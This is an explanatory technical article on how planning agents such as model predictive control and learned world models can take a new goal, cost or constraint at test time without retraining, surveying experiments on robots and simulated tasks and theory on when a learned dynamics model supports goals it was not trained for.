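# Changing Goals and Adding Constraints at Test Time by Replanning

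## What does it mean to change a planner's goal without retraining it?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. A planning agent has a model of its surroundings and a stated objective. It uses the model to simulate possible courses of action, scores them against the objective and carries out the best one it finds. Engineers use planning to run chemical processes, energy systems, robots and self-driving vehicles.

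The objective is a separate part of a planning agent, so a person can replace it at test time, when the trained system is in use and its learned weights normally stay fixed. The main alternative to planning is a trained policy network, which maps an observation directly to an action without search. Training shapes the network around one objective, and the network has no separate part where that objective can be edited afterwards, so changing its behaviour usually requires more training.

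### States, costs and policies

Both kinds of agent start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step in an uncertain world. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) builds it from five parts. For a robot crossing a room, the *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, such as position, heading and speed. An *action* is a command to the wheels for the next fraction of a second. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A *cost* assigns a number to each state and action, for example the distance still to go plus the energy spent. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the outcomes of their own actions, usually uses the negative of the cost, called the *reward*. The *discount factor* γ is a number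 no greater than 1 that shrinks later costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same cost now.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected discounted total cost (or reward) of following that policy from each state. A value function is therefore specific to one cost, and if the cost changes, the old values no longer apply.

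The true transition rule is rarely available, so a planner works with a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers may derive this model from physics or fit it to data. A model learned from rich observations such as camera images is usually called a *world model*. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires the predictions to depend on the agent's actions. A network that generates plausible video of a room regardless of what the robot does can't help the robot choose an action.

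### One cycle of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the most common form of planning during operation. The robot estimates its current state. It simulates candidate action sequences over a limited number of future steps, the *horizon*, and adds up the cost of each. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes where it has ended up, and solves the whole problem again from there. In symbols, following Reiter and colleagues with the discount written out, the problem at each step is

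$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\,\ell(x_k,u_k) \;+\; \gamma^N\,\bar V(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = s,\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0.$$

Here *s* is the current state, *N* is the horizon, and the *u*'s and *x*'s are the planned actions and predicted states. The running cost ℓ is the penalty at each simulated step, and the terminal value function V̄ estimates the total cost after the horizon. The dynamics model is *f*, and *h* collects the constraints, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Many formulations also constrain the final state so that a plan does not end in a state with no safe continuation.

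The planner discards most of each plan because its model makes prediction errors. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that searching again after every real step lets the planner take in feedback from the environment. But replanning can also delay arrival at the goal. If the objective penalizes distance only at the end of the plan, and that end moves forward with every replan, the planner never has a fixed time by which it must arrive. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) observed trained controllers that kept approaching a goal but postponing arrival, which they named "horizon-reset procrastination". In their tests on a block-pushing task, a search planner reached the goal in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block of actions and in 90% when it carried out five blocks first, which is consistent with this explanation.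 A planner's behaviour under a new goal therefore depends on how the new objective interacts with replanning, as well as on the objective itself.

A person can replace ℓ and *h* freely, since the planner only evaluates them. The model *f* comes from physics or from training. The terminal value V̄ is often trained too, in which case it still reflects the old cost.

Systems differ widely in how much of the formula they learn. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the cost is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the encoding of a goal image that the user supplies at test time. Training produces the encoder and the dynamics model but does not determine the goal. By contrast, the agent in *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) learns its dynamics, reward predictor and value function from the same experience of the same task. It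 simulates only three decisions ahead. If the reward were equal at every step and γ were 0.99, about 97% of the discounted total would lie beyond that horizon, where the learned value function would estimate it. Replacing only the reward predictor would therefore change a small part of the score.

Having a model lets an agent change goals without retraining only if the agent also plans with that model at decision time. Gao and colleagues distinguish *decision-time planning*, where the agent searches with its model after seeing the current state, from *background planning*, where it uses simulated experience to improve a policy or value function that it will reuse later. An agent that plans only in the background ends up with a trained policy like any other.

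### Searching by sampling

Solving the formula exactly is usually infeasible, and many recent planners search by sampling. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) starts with a broad bell-shaped distribution over action sequences. It draws a batch of sequences and runs each through the dynamics model to compute its cost. It then keeps the few with the lowest cost, adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to match them, and draws again. After several rounds, the distribution has narrowed around a good plan. The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 10 and runs 15 rounds, so it simulates 4,500 plans to choose one action. On a navigation dataset, the same paper uses 120 sequences and a single round.

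*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) discards nothing outright. It perturbs the current plan at random many times, simulates every variant, and takes a weighted average of them all. Variant *k*, with total cost $S_k$, receives the weight

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\eta}\exp\!\left(-\frac{S_k-\rho}{\lambda}\right),$$

where ρ is the lowest cost in the batch, η makes the weights sum to one, and the temperature λ sets how strongly the average favours cheap plans. Suppose three plans cost 12, 13 and 16. At λ = 1 they receive 72%, 27% and 1% of the weight; at λ = 10 they receive 39%, 35% and 26%. CEM with an elite of two would give the first two plans half each and the third nothing. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, show that both methods are instances of one update rule and differ only in how they turn a plan's score into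 a weight. Both can also go wrong in the same way. If half the good plans pass a table on the left and half on the right, their average drives into the table.

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, ran MPPI on a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. After each action, their planner shifts the rest of the old plan forward and starts the next search from it. This warm start saves a lot of computation, but a violent disturbance can leave every sample clustered around a plan that no longer makes sense, so they draw a small share of samples (under 1%) independently of the old plan. A sudden change of goal causes a similar problem, because the old plan still leads to the old goal.

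Sampling works well when objectives change because it needs no derivatives. The cost function can have sudden jumps, such as the one Williams and colleagues use when a simulated car hits a barrier, and it can include any rule that a computer can evaluate on a predicted trajectory. Derivative-based solvers need smooth functions, but they handle long horizons and many-jointed robots much better than sampling, which Reiter and colleagues note scales poorly to such problems.

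### Paying for the search in advance

An *amortized policy* does its optimization during training, which spreads that computation over all its future decisions. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the underlying problem as finding the *y* that minimizes *f*(*y*; *x*), where *x* is the context (for a robot, its state), *y* is the action, and *f* now stands for the objective. A planner solves this problem afresh for each *x*. A fully amortized model instead learns the map from *x* to the solution and, by definition, does not use the objective after training. This makes it fast, but it also means the model cannot respond to a change in the objective without retraining.

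A trained network can be much faster than a solver. In Amos's example from statistical inference, the network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch. In control, Bansal and colleagues found that CEM used 45,000 model predictions per plan, while their amortized controller, which proposes a plan and then corrects it three times, used 20. The controller was only 3 to 49 times faster in clock time. On the block-pushing task, it succeeded in 94% of trials and CEM in 34% when both replanned after every block of actions. When both carried out five blocks of actions before replanning, the controller succeeded in 88% and CEM in 90%.

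That controller takes a picture of the goal as an input, so it accepts a new goal location without retraining. An amortized policy's weights fix only the parts of the objective that its inputs don't specify. A policy trained on many destinations can go to a new one of the same kind, but it has no input for a request to keep off the rug on the way.

Some systems can either act directly or plan. Hou and colleagues describe Cosmos Policy, a robot controller built on a video-generating network, which outputs actions together with predicted future states and their values. In direct mode, the robot executes the action. In planning mode, it uses the predicted states and values to rank several candidate actions. The values still come from training, so switching to planning mode does not by itself let users change the goal without retraining.

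### Five changes to one robot's task

Suppose the robot's planner has found two routes to the door. The straight route crosses a thick rug and takes 8 seconds and 40 joules, while the detour takes 11 seconds and 30 joules. The planner counts one point per second and 0.1 points per joule, then picks the route with the lower total. The straight route totals 12 points and the detour 14, so the robot goes straight.

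| Change | Example | What someone edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal location | Go to the charging dock | The target inside ℓ and V̄ | Both routes end in the wrong place; the planner searches again with the same model |
| New cost term | 3 points for crossing the rug | An added term in ℓ | 15 against 14: detour |
| New hard constraint | Never touch the rug | An added condition in *h* | The straight route drops out at any price |
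| New weighting | 0.5 points per joule | A coefficient in ℓ | 28 against 26: detour |
| Changed dynamics | The floor is wet and the wheels slip | The model *f* | The times and energies are themselves wrong |

The planner could even handle the new cost term, the hard constraint and the new weighting by rescoring its old simulations. All of this assumes that the model predicts what the new objective refers to. If the robot's state leaves out the rug, the planner cannot penalize crossing it. It also assumes that V̄ is absent or up to date, because a value function learned for the door would keep favouring plans that lead there.

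A cost term and a hard constraint can produce the same detour, but a plan can violate only the cost term to save time. With a penalty of 1 point for crossing the rug, the straight route would have a total cost of 13 and the robot would still take it. A hard constraint would rule that route out however much time it saved. But if a sofa blocks the detour, no plan satisfies every condition and the solver returns nothing. Reiter and colleagues advise that, for this reason, practical controllers often use soft constraints, which a plan may break for a large penalty. Because the model's predictions are never exact, a planner that must stay within a hard limit in the real room also has to plan for a stricter one.

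A person can decide on a new objective, and the planner can use it at once. Changed dynamics, such as a more slippery floor, are different because the planner's model has to match the real environment. Unless an engineer knows the new friction coefficient and can enter it into a physics-based model, the agent has to learn the change from experience. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) handles this case by keeping the learned reward predictor frozen at test time while the dynamics predictor continues to train. For the other four changes, the dynamics model stays fixed and the way its predictions are scored changes.

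Reiter and colleagues list adaptability as "inherent" to MPC, and write that when the cost changes, reinforcement learning "needs retraining" and may need a whole new set of training data. They call the comparison simplified and conceptual, and do not quantify the difference. On a given task, the measured gap in performance is often modest. Most studies with a known model found that MPC did better, with costs less than 4% lower in two cases and 16% lower in another, while a trained policy did better in real-world drone racing. Margins like these would rarely justify thousands of simulations per decision. Much of the case for planning therefore depends on how much better a replanning agent does than a policy after someone moves the goal, adds a cost or imposes a limit, and on how much computation and model accuracy it needs to do so.

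## What do experiments show when a planner is given a new goal or cost?

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a replaced objective in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained a planner on recordings of an agent wandering, then reversed its goal. The agent is a dot in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms joined by one door. The recordings held 3 million steps and no rewards. The planner, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), learned two networks from them. An encoder compresses each picture into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action.

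To send the dot to a goal, PLDM uses MPPI to search for the actions that minimize

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert E(s_g)-\hat z_t\rVert,$$

where *E* is the encoder, $s_g$ is a picture of the goal, $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state after *t* actions, and *H* is the horizon. Training fixes *E* and the predictor but not the formula for *C*.

### Reversing the cost

For the new task, Sobal and colleagues added a second dot that pursued the agent along the shortest path. Without further training, they set $s_g$ to the pursuer's position and minimized −*C* instead of *C*, so the best plans took the agent farthest from the pursuer. The agent succeeded if it stayed at least 1.4 pixels from the pursuer for 100 steps. The cost includes only the pursuer's current position, so the agent plans as if the pursuer stood still. Replanning after every step corrects for this.

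The researchers ran the same chase with HILP, a *zero-shot* method, meaning that its trained policy takes a description of a new task as input. HILP's policy moves through the latent space in whatever direction it is given, which here was away from the pursuer. The paper plots results for pursuers of different speeds. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and ended the episodes farther from the pursuer.

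Sobal and colleagues did not test the four goal-conditioned policies used in their other experiments because, they argue, a policy trained to reach a given state has no way to avoid one. This is true of the policies on their own, but a person could compute the point farthest from the pursuer at every step and give it to such a policy as its goal. This baseline would be crude but might do reasonably well in two empty rooms. The experiment also has no agent trained for evasion from the start, which would show how close PLDM came to the best possible score. The results show that one edit can reverse a planner's behaviour and that this worked better than the equivalent edit to HILP, but they don't show how well an adapted policy would have done.

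### Replacing the whole reward

In *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) replaced the objective of their planner, D-MPC, with a reward that, unlike a reversed cost, does not measure distance to a single state. D-MPC uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove random noise from examples and can then generate new examples by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. One network generates sequences of actions like those in the training data, and another generates the states that would follow. At each step the planner samples 64 sequences of 32 actions and acts on the best one.

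The researchers trained D-MPC on recordings of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They then discarded the learned objective and put in a reward for height alone:

$$f(h)=5\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-h^{*})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.0005,$$

where *h* is the robot's height and *h*\* is the target. The robot starts at a height of 1.25. With a target of 1.2 it balanced in place, with 0.9 it lunged forward with its head down, and with 1.4 it jumped repeatedly. According to Zhou and colleagues, the training data contained none of these behaviours. The reward is also very narrow. A robot standing at 1.25 when the target is 1.4 earns less than a billionth of the maximum. D-MPC can still use such a reward because it only has to rank its samples, and a plan that gets slightly higher beats one that doesn't.

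In two of the three demonstrations the robot fell, once after leaning too far forward in a lunge and once after its third jump. The original objective included a penalty of 100 for falling, but the height reward that replaced it did not. D-MPC also allows a weighted sum of the old and new objectives, which would have kept the penalty, but the researchers set the old objective's weight to zero to show the effect of the new reward alone. Anyone who replaces an objective outright has to restate whatever the old one covered, including staying upright.

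This evidence is thin because it consists of one example episode for each height, with no success rates and no adapted policy for comparison. Zhou and colleagues also tried the same rewards on Diffuser, an earlier planner from 2022. Diffuser uses a single diffusion model to generate states and actions together, and it steers generation towards high reward. They saw no significant difference between the two planners, so a separate dynamics model brought no visible benefit when only the reward changed.

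Having a separate dynamics model helped when the robot itself changed. Limiting the torque at one foot joint cut D-MPC's score from 76 to 23. Retraining only the dynamics model on 100 episodes from the damaged robot raised the score to 31. Diffuser has no separate dynamics model, so all of it had to be retrained, and its score dropped from 26 to 7. Even D-MPC regained only a small part of the score it had lost.

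### Steering a real robot

Diffuser's method of steering is also the basis of the most extensive hardware test. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, used it to control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Their planner, Diffusion-MPC, generates a short trajectory τ of states and actions. It aims to sample from the distribution

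$$\pi(\tau)\;\propto\;p_\theta(\tau)\,\exp(\lambda R(\tau))\,\mathbf 1\{\tau\in\mathcal C\}.$$

The first factor, $p_\theta$, is the diffusion model, which favours trajectories that resemble its training data. The second favours trajectories with a high reward *R*, and λ sets how strongly. The third is zero for any trajectory outside the set of permitted ones, *C*. A user can change *R* and *C* at test time while $p_\theta$ stays as it is. The planner approximates this distribution as follows:

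1. It fills several candidate trajectories with random noise and sets the first state of each to the robot's current state.
2. The diffusion model removes some of the noise from every candidate.
3. The planner computes the gradient of the reward, which gives the direction in which small changes to a trajectory would raise its reward, and shifts each candidate that way.
4. It projects each candidate onto the constraints. For a joint limit, this means replacing any planned angle beyond the limit with the limit itself.
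5. It resets the first state, which the earlier steps may have disturbed, and returns to step 2. After ten rounds it ranks the finished candidates by reward and the robot follows the best.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues turned on each of these components separately and measured the penalty under each new objective. Lower penalties are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| New objective | Steering off | Ranking 100 candidates | Gradient, one candidate | Gradient and ranking | Projection, one candidate |
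|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower joints | 0.973 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.684 | 0.553 |
| More bent rear legs | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.209 | 0.204 | 0.168 |
| Balance | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.551 | 0.662 |
| Energy | 0.825 | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.482 | 0.700 |

The robot followed its speed commands almost as well as before, so these reductions did not come from standing still. Ranking barely improved the leg posture, presumably because none of the 100 candidates had the legs bent much further than usual. The gradient and the projection can push a trajectory beyond what the model would generate by itself. But projection did not bring the posture penalty to zero. It guarantees only that the planned angles obey the limit, and the robot's real joints may not follow the plan, especially where the limit lies outside the training data.

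The researchers started the real robot with its battery at 50%, commanded it to walk at 0.6 metres per second and read the charge every 10 metres. With the energy reward, the robot used 20% less energy and lifted its feet less. To test balance, they swung a 3.8 kg weight into its trunk. The success rate rose from 0.9 to 1.0 on the easiest setting, from 0.8 to 1.0 on the middle one and from 0.6 to 0.9 on the hardest. If each rate comes from ten pushes, as the rounding suggests, the hardest setting alone is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three settings combined would give 29 successes out of 30, up from 23, which is harder to attribute to chance.

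In another test, a height reward lowered the robot's body from 25 cm to 18 cm while it was operating. The training data included walking at both heights but no transitions between them, so the planner had to compose the transition itself. This is modest evidence that a new objective can produce new behaviour.

In the energy and balance tests, Huang and colleagues compared the steered robot with the same robot with steering switched off. They did not compare it with a policy retrained to save energy or resist pushes, so the 20% gain is over a controller that had not been given the goal of saving energy.

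Some of the new objectives required training. The researchers could write formulas for joint angles, joint speeds and balance because the planner's trajectories contain those quantities. Body height is missing from the robot's observations, so they trained a network to estimate a height reward from the trajectory. They trained other networks for energy use and for lifting the feet on rough ground. The planner's weights stayed fixed, but a user would have needed data and a training run before the robot could pursue any of these learned objectives.

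The planner became usable only after a second round of training. Huang and colleagues first trained it on 4,000 simulated trajectories from an ordinary reinforcement learning policy. In real 10-metre walks, that version succeeded in 20% of runs at 0.5 metres per second, 10% at 0.7 and none at 1.0. They then let the planner act in simulations with varied friction, weight and motor strength, and retrained it on the trajectories that earned the highest returns. Afterwards it completed every run at all three speeds. Changing the objective at test time took little extra work because this training had already produced a model that could keep the robot upright.

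Diffusion-MPC uses a warm start, like the planner for the dirt-track car. Together with starting each new plan three steps early, this cut the delay from 198 to about 22 milliseconds. But when the researchers commanded the robot to walk forward, then turn, then walk backward, it failed at walking backward unless the planner also refreshed its stored plan. Refreshing let the robot do all three without slowing the computation. The commands are inputs to the diffusion model, not terms in the reward, so this is only indirect evidence about how a planner should restart its search when the goal changes.

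### Ruling out actions

*Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested constraints instead of rewards. Its billion-parameter model generates the next camera view from recent views and a movement command. To reach a place shown in a photograph, the planner uses CEM to search for eight commands, covering two seconds, whose predicted final view looks most like the photograph. Without constraints, the planner's average trajectory error on one dataset of robot journeys was 1.13, against 1.93 for NoMaD, a policy trained for the same kind of task.

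Bar and colleagues then imposed three rules, such as "turn for three steps before moving forward". They enforced each rule by setting the forbidden part of a command to zero and letting CEM optimize the rest. The test measures how much each rule interferes with reaching the goal. The finding that the planner met all the constraints follows from the method, because the planner could not break them.

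| Rule | Change in final position | Change in final heading |
|---|---|---|
| Forward for five steps, then turn | +0.36 | +0.61 |
| Turn for three steps, then forward | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| Straight for three steps, then forward | +0.08 | +0.22 |

These figures are relative to planning without the rule, and they appear to be changes in error, since one is negative. The paper calls the losses minor, which seems fair for the second and third rules. But if the heading is in radians, as the paper's formulas imply, the first rule increased the heading error by about 35 degrees.

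A user could also zero the commands of a policy such as NoMaD, blocking its forward motion for three steps and letting it continue from wherever it ended up. The planner should have an advantage because it can account for the rule in advance when choosing its turns, whereas the policy would only react. Bar and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their objective also has a term for avoiding unsafe states, such as being near a cliff edge, but they report tests only of rules about actions. Rules about states are harder because the planner must correctly predict that a plan leads to the cliff.

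### What the planner gives up on the old task

When Sobal and colleagues tested six methods in the two-room experiment with plentiful good data, the planner, PLDM, did worst at ordinary goal-reaching. It succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 86% to 96% for the goal-conditioned policies and 100% for HILP. A replaceable objective is less attractive if the planner is worse at the task people usually want.

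Which method did best depended on the training data. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded almost half the time and outperformed the other methods. In a separate maze task, it was the only method that reliably solved layouts it hadn't been trained on, even after training on just five. But when the researchers removed every recording in which the dot passed through the door, PLDM's success rate fell to 34%, while HILP's stayed at 100%.

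Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM loses on good data because it learns only the environment's dynamics and so cannot copy the skilful routes in the recordings. The cost may also be at fault. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) points out that when there are obstacles, the distance between latent states differs from the distance an agent has to travel. A goal just behind a wall gets a low cost even if the door is far away, and heading for the door raises the cost at first. Because the cost depends only on the present state and the goal, an agent that returns to the same spot makes the same plan again and can circle indefinitely. A larger search may not help, because it still minimises the same misleading cost. The paper's remedy also changes the objective at test time, by adding a term that depends on where the agent has already been in the current episode, while the planner's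 networks stay frozen.

Two other studies support the view that these planners are limited by how plans are scored as well as by the model. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang examined planners that score the last state of a plan but execute only its first part. Scoring the last state the agent would reach before replanning repaired performance on a two-room task and a block-pushing task. PLDM sums its cost over the whole horizon, so this fault cannot explain its result. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) addresses a different problem. The standard cost there averages squared differences over 327,680 numbers that describe the image, so a change in an irrelevant corner counts as much as a change in the object that matters. The study kept the encoder and world model fixed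 and trained a better cost. When the goal changes, a planner whose model predicts well can therefore still fail because the new cost is a poor guide to progress.

D-MPC shows that a planner can perform about as well as a strong policy on familiar tasks. Across six simulated locomotion datasets, it averaged 66.0, compared with 67.5 for IQL and 65.5 for CQL, two strong policies. It works from direct measurements of the robot's joints rather than images, and it has a learned estimate of future reward, which PLDM lacks.

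Both planners were much slower than policies. PLDM took 13.44 seconds to compute a 200-step episode, while a goal-conditioned policy took 0.12 seconds. D-MPC took about 94 milliseconds per step on a data-centre GPU, while a small policy network took 0.35 milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate D-MPC's choices. It ran as fast as a policy and averaged 65.1, almost matching the planner, but it would have to be trained to imitate the planner again for a new reward.

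### What a fair comparison with a policy would need

Many newer planning tests don't show whether a planner can handle a truly different goal, because it can do well by reproducing short trajectories from its training data. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), the goal is the state that a recorded trajectory reached 25 steps after the starting point. The agent has 50 steps to get there and makes at most two plans. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) also sets its goals 25 steps ahead.

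*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) moves the goal much further. In two of its environments, the goal is in one corner room during training and in the opposite corner room at test time. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the boxes have to go to the opposite side. The researchers start the agent at increasing distances from the goal to find the distance at which planning fails. They also fine-tune a policy for the new goals inside the world model. The planning and policy scores are not directly comparable, because the planning tests use fixed difficulty levels and the policy tests use random starting positions.

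Other tests change the whole task but not a planner's cost. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports on DreamZero, a robot controller that generates video of the future together with its actions. On ten tasks absent from its training data, including untying shoelaces and ironing, DreamZero completed 39.5% of the task on average, compared with 16.3% for pretrained policies without video prediction. Those policies often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. The result suggests that learning to predict helps a robot with unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't show how much an editable objective helps, because both kinds of controller received the new task as an instruction rather than through an edited objective.

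A better test would first isolate the objective. *Progress-JEPA* does this by comparing plan costs with the same trained model, 50 episodes, search method and ten random seeds, so any difference in success comes from the cost.

The choice of baselines matters just as much. *ASPECT* (2026) is not about planning, but it includes baselines that the planning studies lack. It tests a policy that learned to find a blue box and must now find a yellow duck. The policy scored 8.4 when a language model related the new object to the old one, and 2.8 without that help. With further training on the duck, the original policy reached 8.0 after 20,000 steps and 10.0 when training ran to completion. A planner's advantage could shrink in the same way, and an experiment that includes only the unadapted policy would not show it.

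The policy should also receive the same information as the planner. In the chase, PLDM received a precise cost for the new task, so a fair comparison would give the policy the best goal or direction that someone could derive from that cost. In the constraint tests, it would block the forbidden actions for the policy. Researchers would then have to count each method's preparation, including training any reward network for the planner, and its computation during use. Which method requires less overall depends on how many decisions the agent makes before the objective changes again.

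Finally, experiments have to measure success in the environment rather than by the planner's own score. A plan can score well under the model and still fail on the robot, as partly happened with Diffusion-MPC's joint limits. Running the same search with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model would help locate the cause of such failures. If the planner succeeds with the simulator but fails with the learned model, the problem is in the model. If it fails with both, the problem is in the new cost or the search.

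## When can a learned model serve a goal it was not trained for?

A planner can use a learned dynamics model for a new goal only if the model predicts what the new cost function measures and its predictions hold in the states that the new plan visits. A household robot's model can work well on the old task and still fail either condition. It might omit the rug because nothing in its training depended on the rug, or it might include the rug but predict badly at high speed because the robot has only driven slowly.

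### Models that are right for one reward only

Researchers sometimes let a model ignore things on purpose. Predicting every detail of a camera image uses up a network's capacity, and most of the details have no effect on the reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model can safely leave out. Their definition uses the *Bellman operator*, which looks one step ahead. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, it computes

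$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big],$$

the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, with the action *a* chosen by π. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions cannot tell the models apart.

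In a world with two states, lamp off and lamp on, pressing the switch flips the lamp and waiting leaves it unchanged. The old reward is −1 for each press and 0 for waiting. The new reward is 1 for every step that ends with the lamp on. A learned model wrongly predicts that the lamp never changes. With the lamp initially off, three plans score as follows.

| Plan | Old reward, real world | Old reward, model | New reward, real world | New reward, model |
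|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, wait, wait | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Press, press, press | −3 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

The model is value equivalent to the real world for every policy and every function that assigns both states the same number. Planning for the old reward uses only functions of this kind, because waiting is best whether the lamp is on or off, so the planner finds the optimal plan. Under the new reward, even if it is written correctly, every plan scores zero, so the planner has no basis for choosing to press the switch.

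In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for larger problems. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on the value of any policy, a model can predict arbitrary changes in that part and still lead to an optimal policy. A learned encoder may drop such a part from the latent state altogether, which makes it impossible to write a cost for it.

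Training a model on more rewards narrows the set of possible models. Each added policy or function rules out some of them, and with all policies and functions only the true model remains. Reaching that point can take many rewards. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. If a model has to be right for every policy and for ten functions, none of which is a combination of the others, the bound that Grimm and colleagues prove still allows up to 36,000 of those numbers to remain undetermined.

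Dynamics are easier to recover from values in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that when such a world has finitely many states, exact values for a single reward almost always determine the dynamics. Each state normally has a different value, so the next state can be identified from its value. The lamp is an exception because both states have the same value under the old reward. When results are random, one number cannot identify a distribution over next states, and their guarantee requires at least as many rewards as there are states.

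They also tried this on a simulated two-jointed arm. They trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions, extracted the dynamics implied by the agents' learned values, and trained new policies inside the extracted model. Those policies were close to optimal on goals of a different kind, including reaching a particular joint velocity. A handful of varied goals may therefore be enough to recover a useful model of a simple body. But this arm has no randomness, and the agents received its joint angles and velocities directly instead of having to infer them from images.

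### How model error becomes planning error

Most learned models are approximately right about many things, which value equivalence does not cover. The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), relates the size of a model's errors to the errors in its values. Let *P* be the true transition probabilities and $\hat P$ the learned ones, with the same reward in both. For any policy π, the true value $V^\pi$ and the model's estimate $\hat V^\pi$ differ by

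$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(x,a)\sim d^\pi_s}\Big[\sum_{x'}\big(P(x'|x,a)-\hat P(x'|x,a)\big)\,\hat V^\pi(x')\Big].$$

Here $d^\pi_s$ describes how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action in the real world, starting from *s* and counting later visits less. A model error therefore matters only at states and actions the policy reaches, and only if the predicted next state differs in value from the real one. A new reward changes both the policy and the values, so errors that were harmless under the old reward can start to matter.

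Now suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that the model never puts more than a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then

$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound holds for every reward in the range, so a sufficiently accurate model can serve any goal, but the accuracy required is very high. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the bound is 99, which guarantees almost nothing. If it misplaces 0.01%, the bound is about 1. The policy that looks best in the model can fall short of the real optimum by up to twice the bound. For robots, the bound also requires assuming that nearby states have similar values. Without this assumption, a deterministic model that predicts a position one millimetre off has misplaced all of the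 probability.

Collecting enough data for every reward also takes many episodes. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that explores before it learns what the reward is. After exploring, their algorithm can find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, for any number of rewards. With *S* states and *A* actions, the number of episodes it needs grows as $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ when ε is small, ignoring logarithms and the length of an episode. They also proved that no method can avoid the factor $S^2A$ in the worst case. For one reward known in advance, the number grows only as $SA/\varepsilon^2$.

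The extra factor of *S* arises because an agent preparing for any reward has to estimate the probability of every next state. With one reward, it needs only the average value of the next state, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on how many states there are. In a world of 1,000 states, preparing for any reward therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as much data. Neural networks can generalize from one state to another, so this isn't an estimate of how much data a robot would need, but it explains why data that is ample for one goal can be far too little for others.

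### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by planning with a value-equivalent model. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own actions, but its latent states do not have to describe the board. During search, a network called the *policy prior*, trained to imitate earlier choices, steers MuZero towards actions it would probably take anyway.

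*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines MuZero agents trained on two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. The researchers compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence would really earn. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The researchers then replaced the policy prior with one that treated all actions alike, and the value network with random continuations inside the model. This search failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent on Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator.

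These tests kept the original reward. A new goal would probably give worse results, because it requires actions the old policy seldom took. The policy prior can't be relied on to help either, since it would pull the search back towards the old goal.

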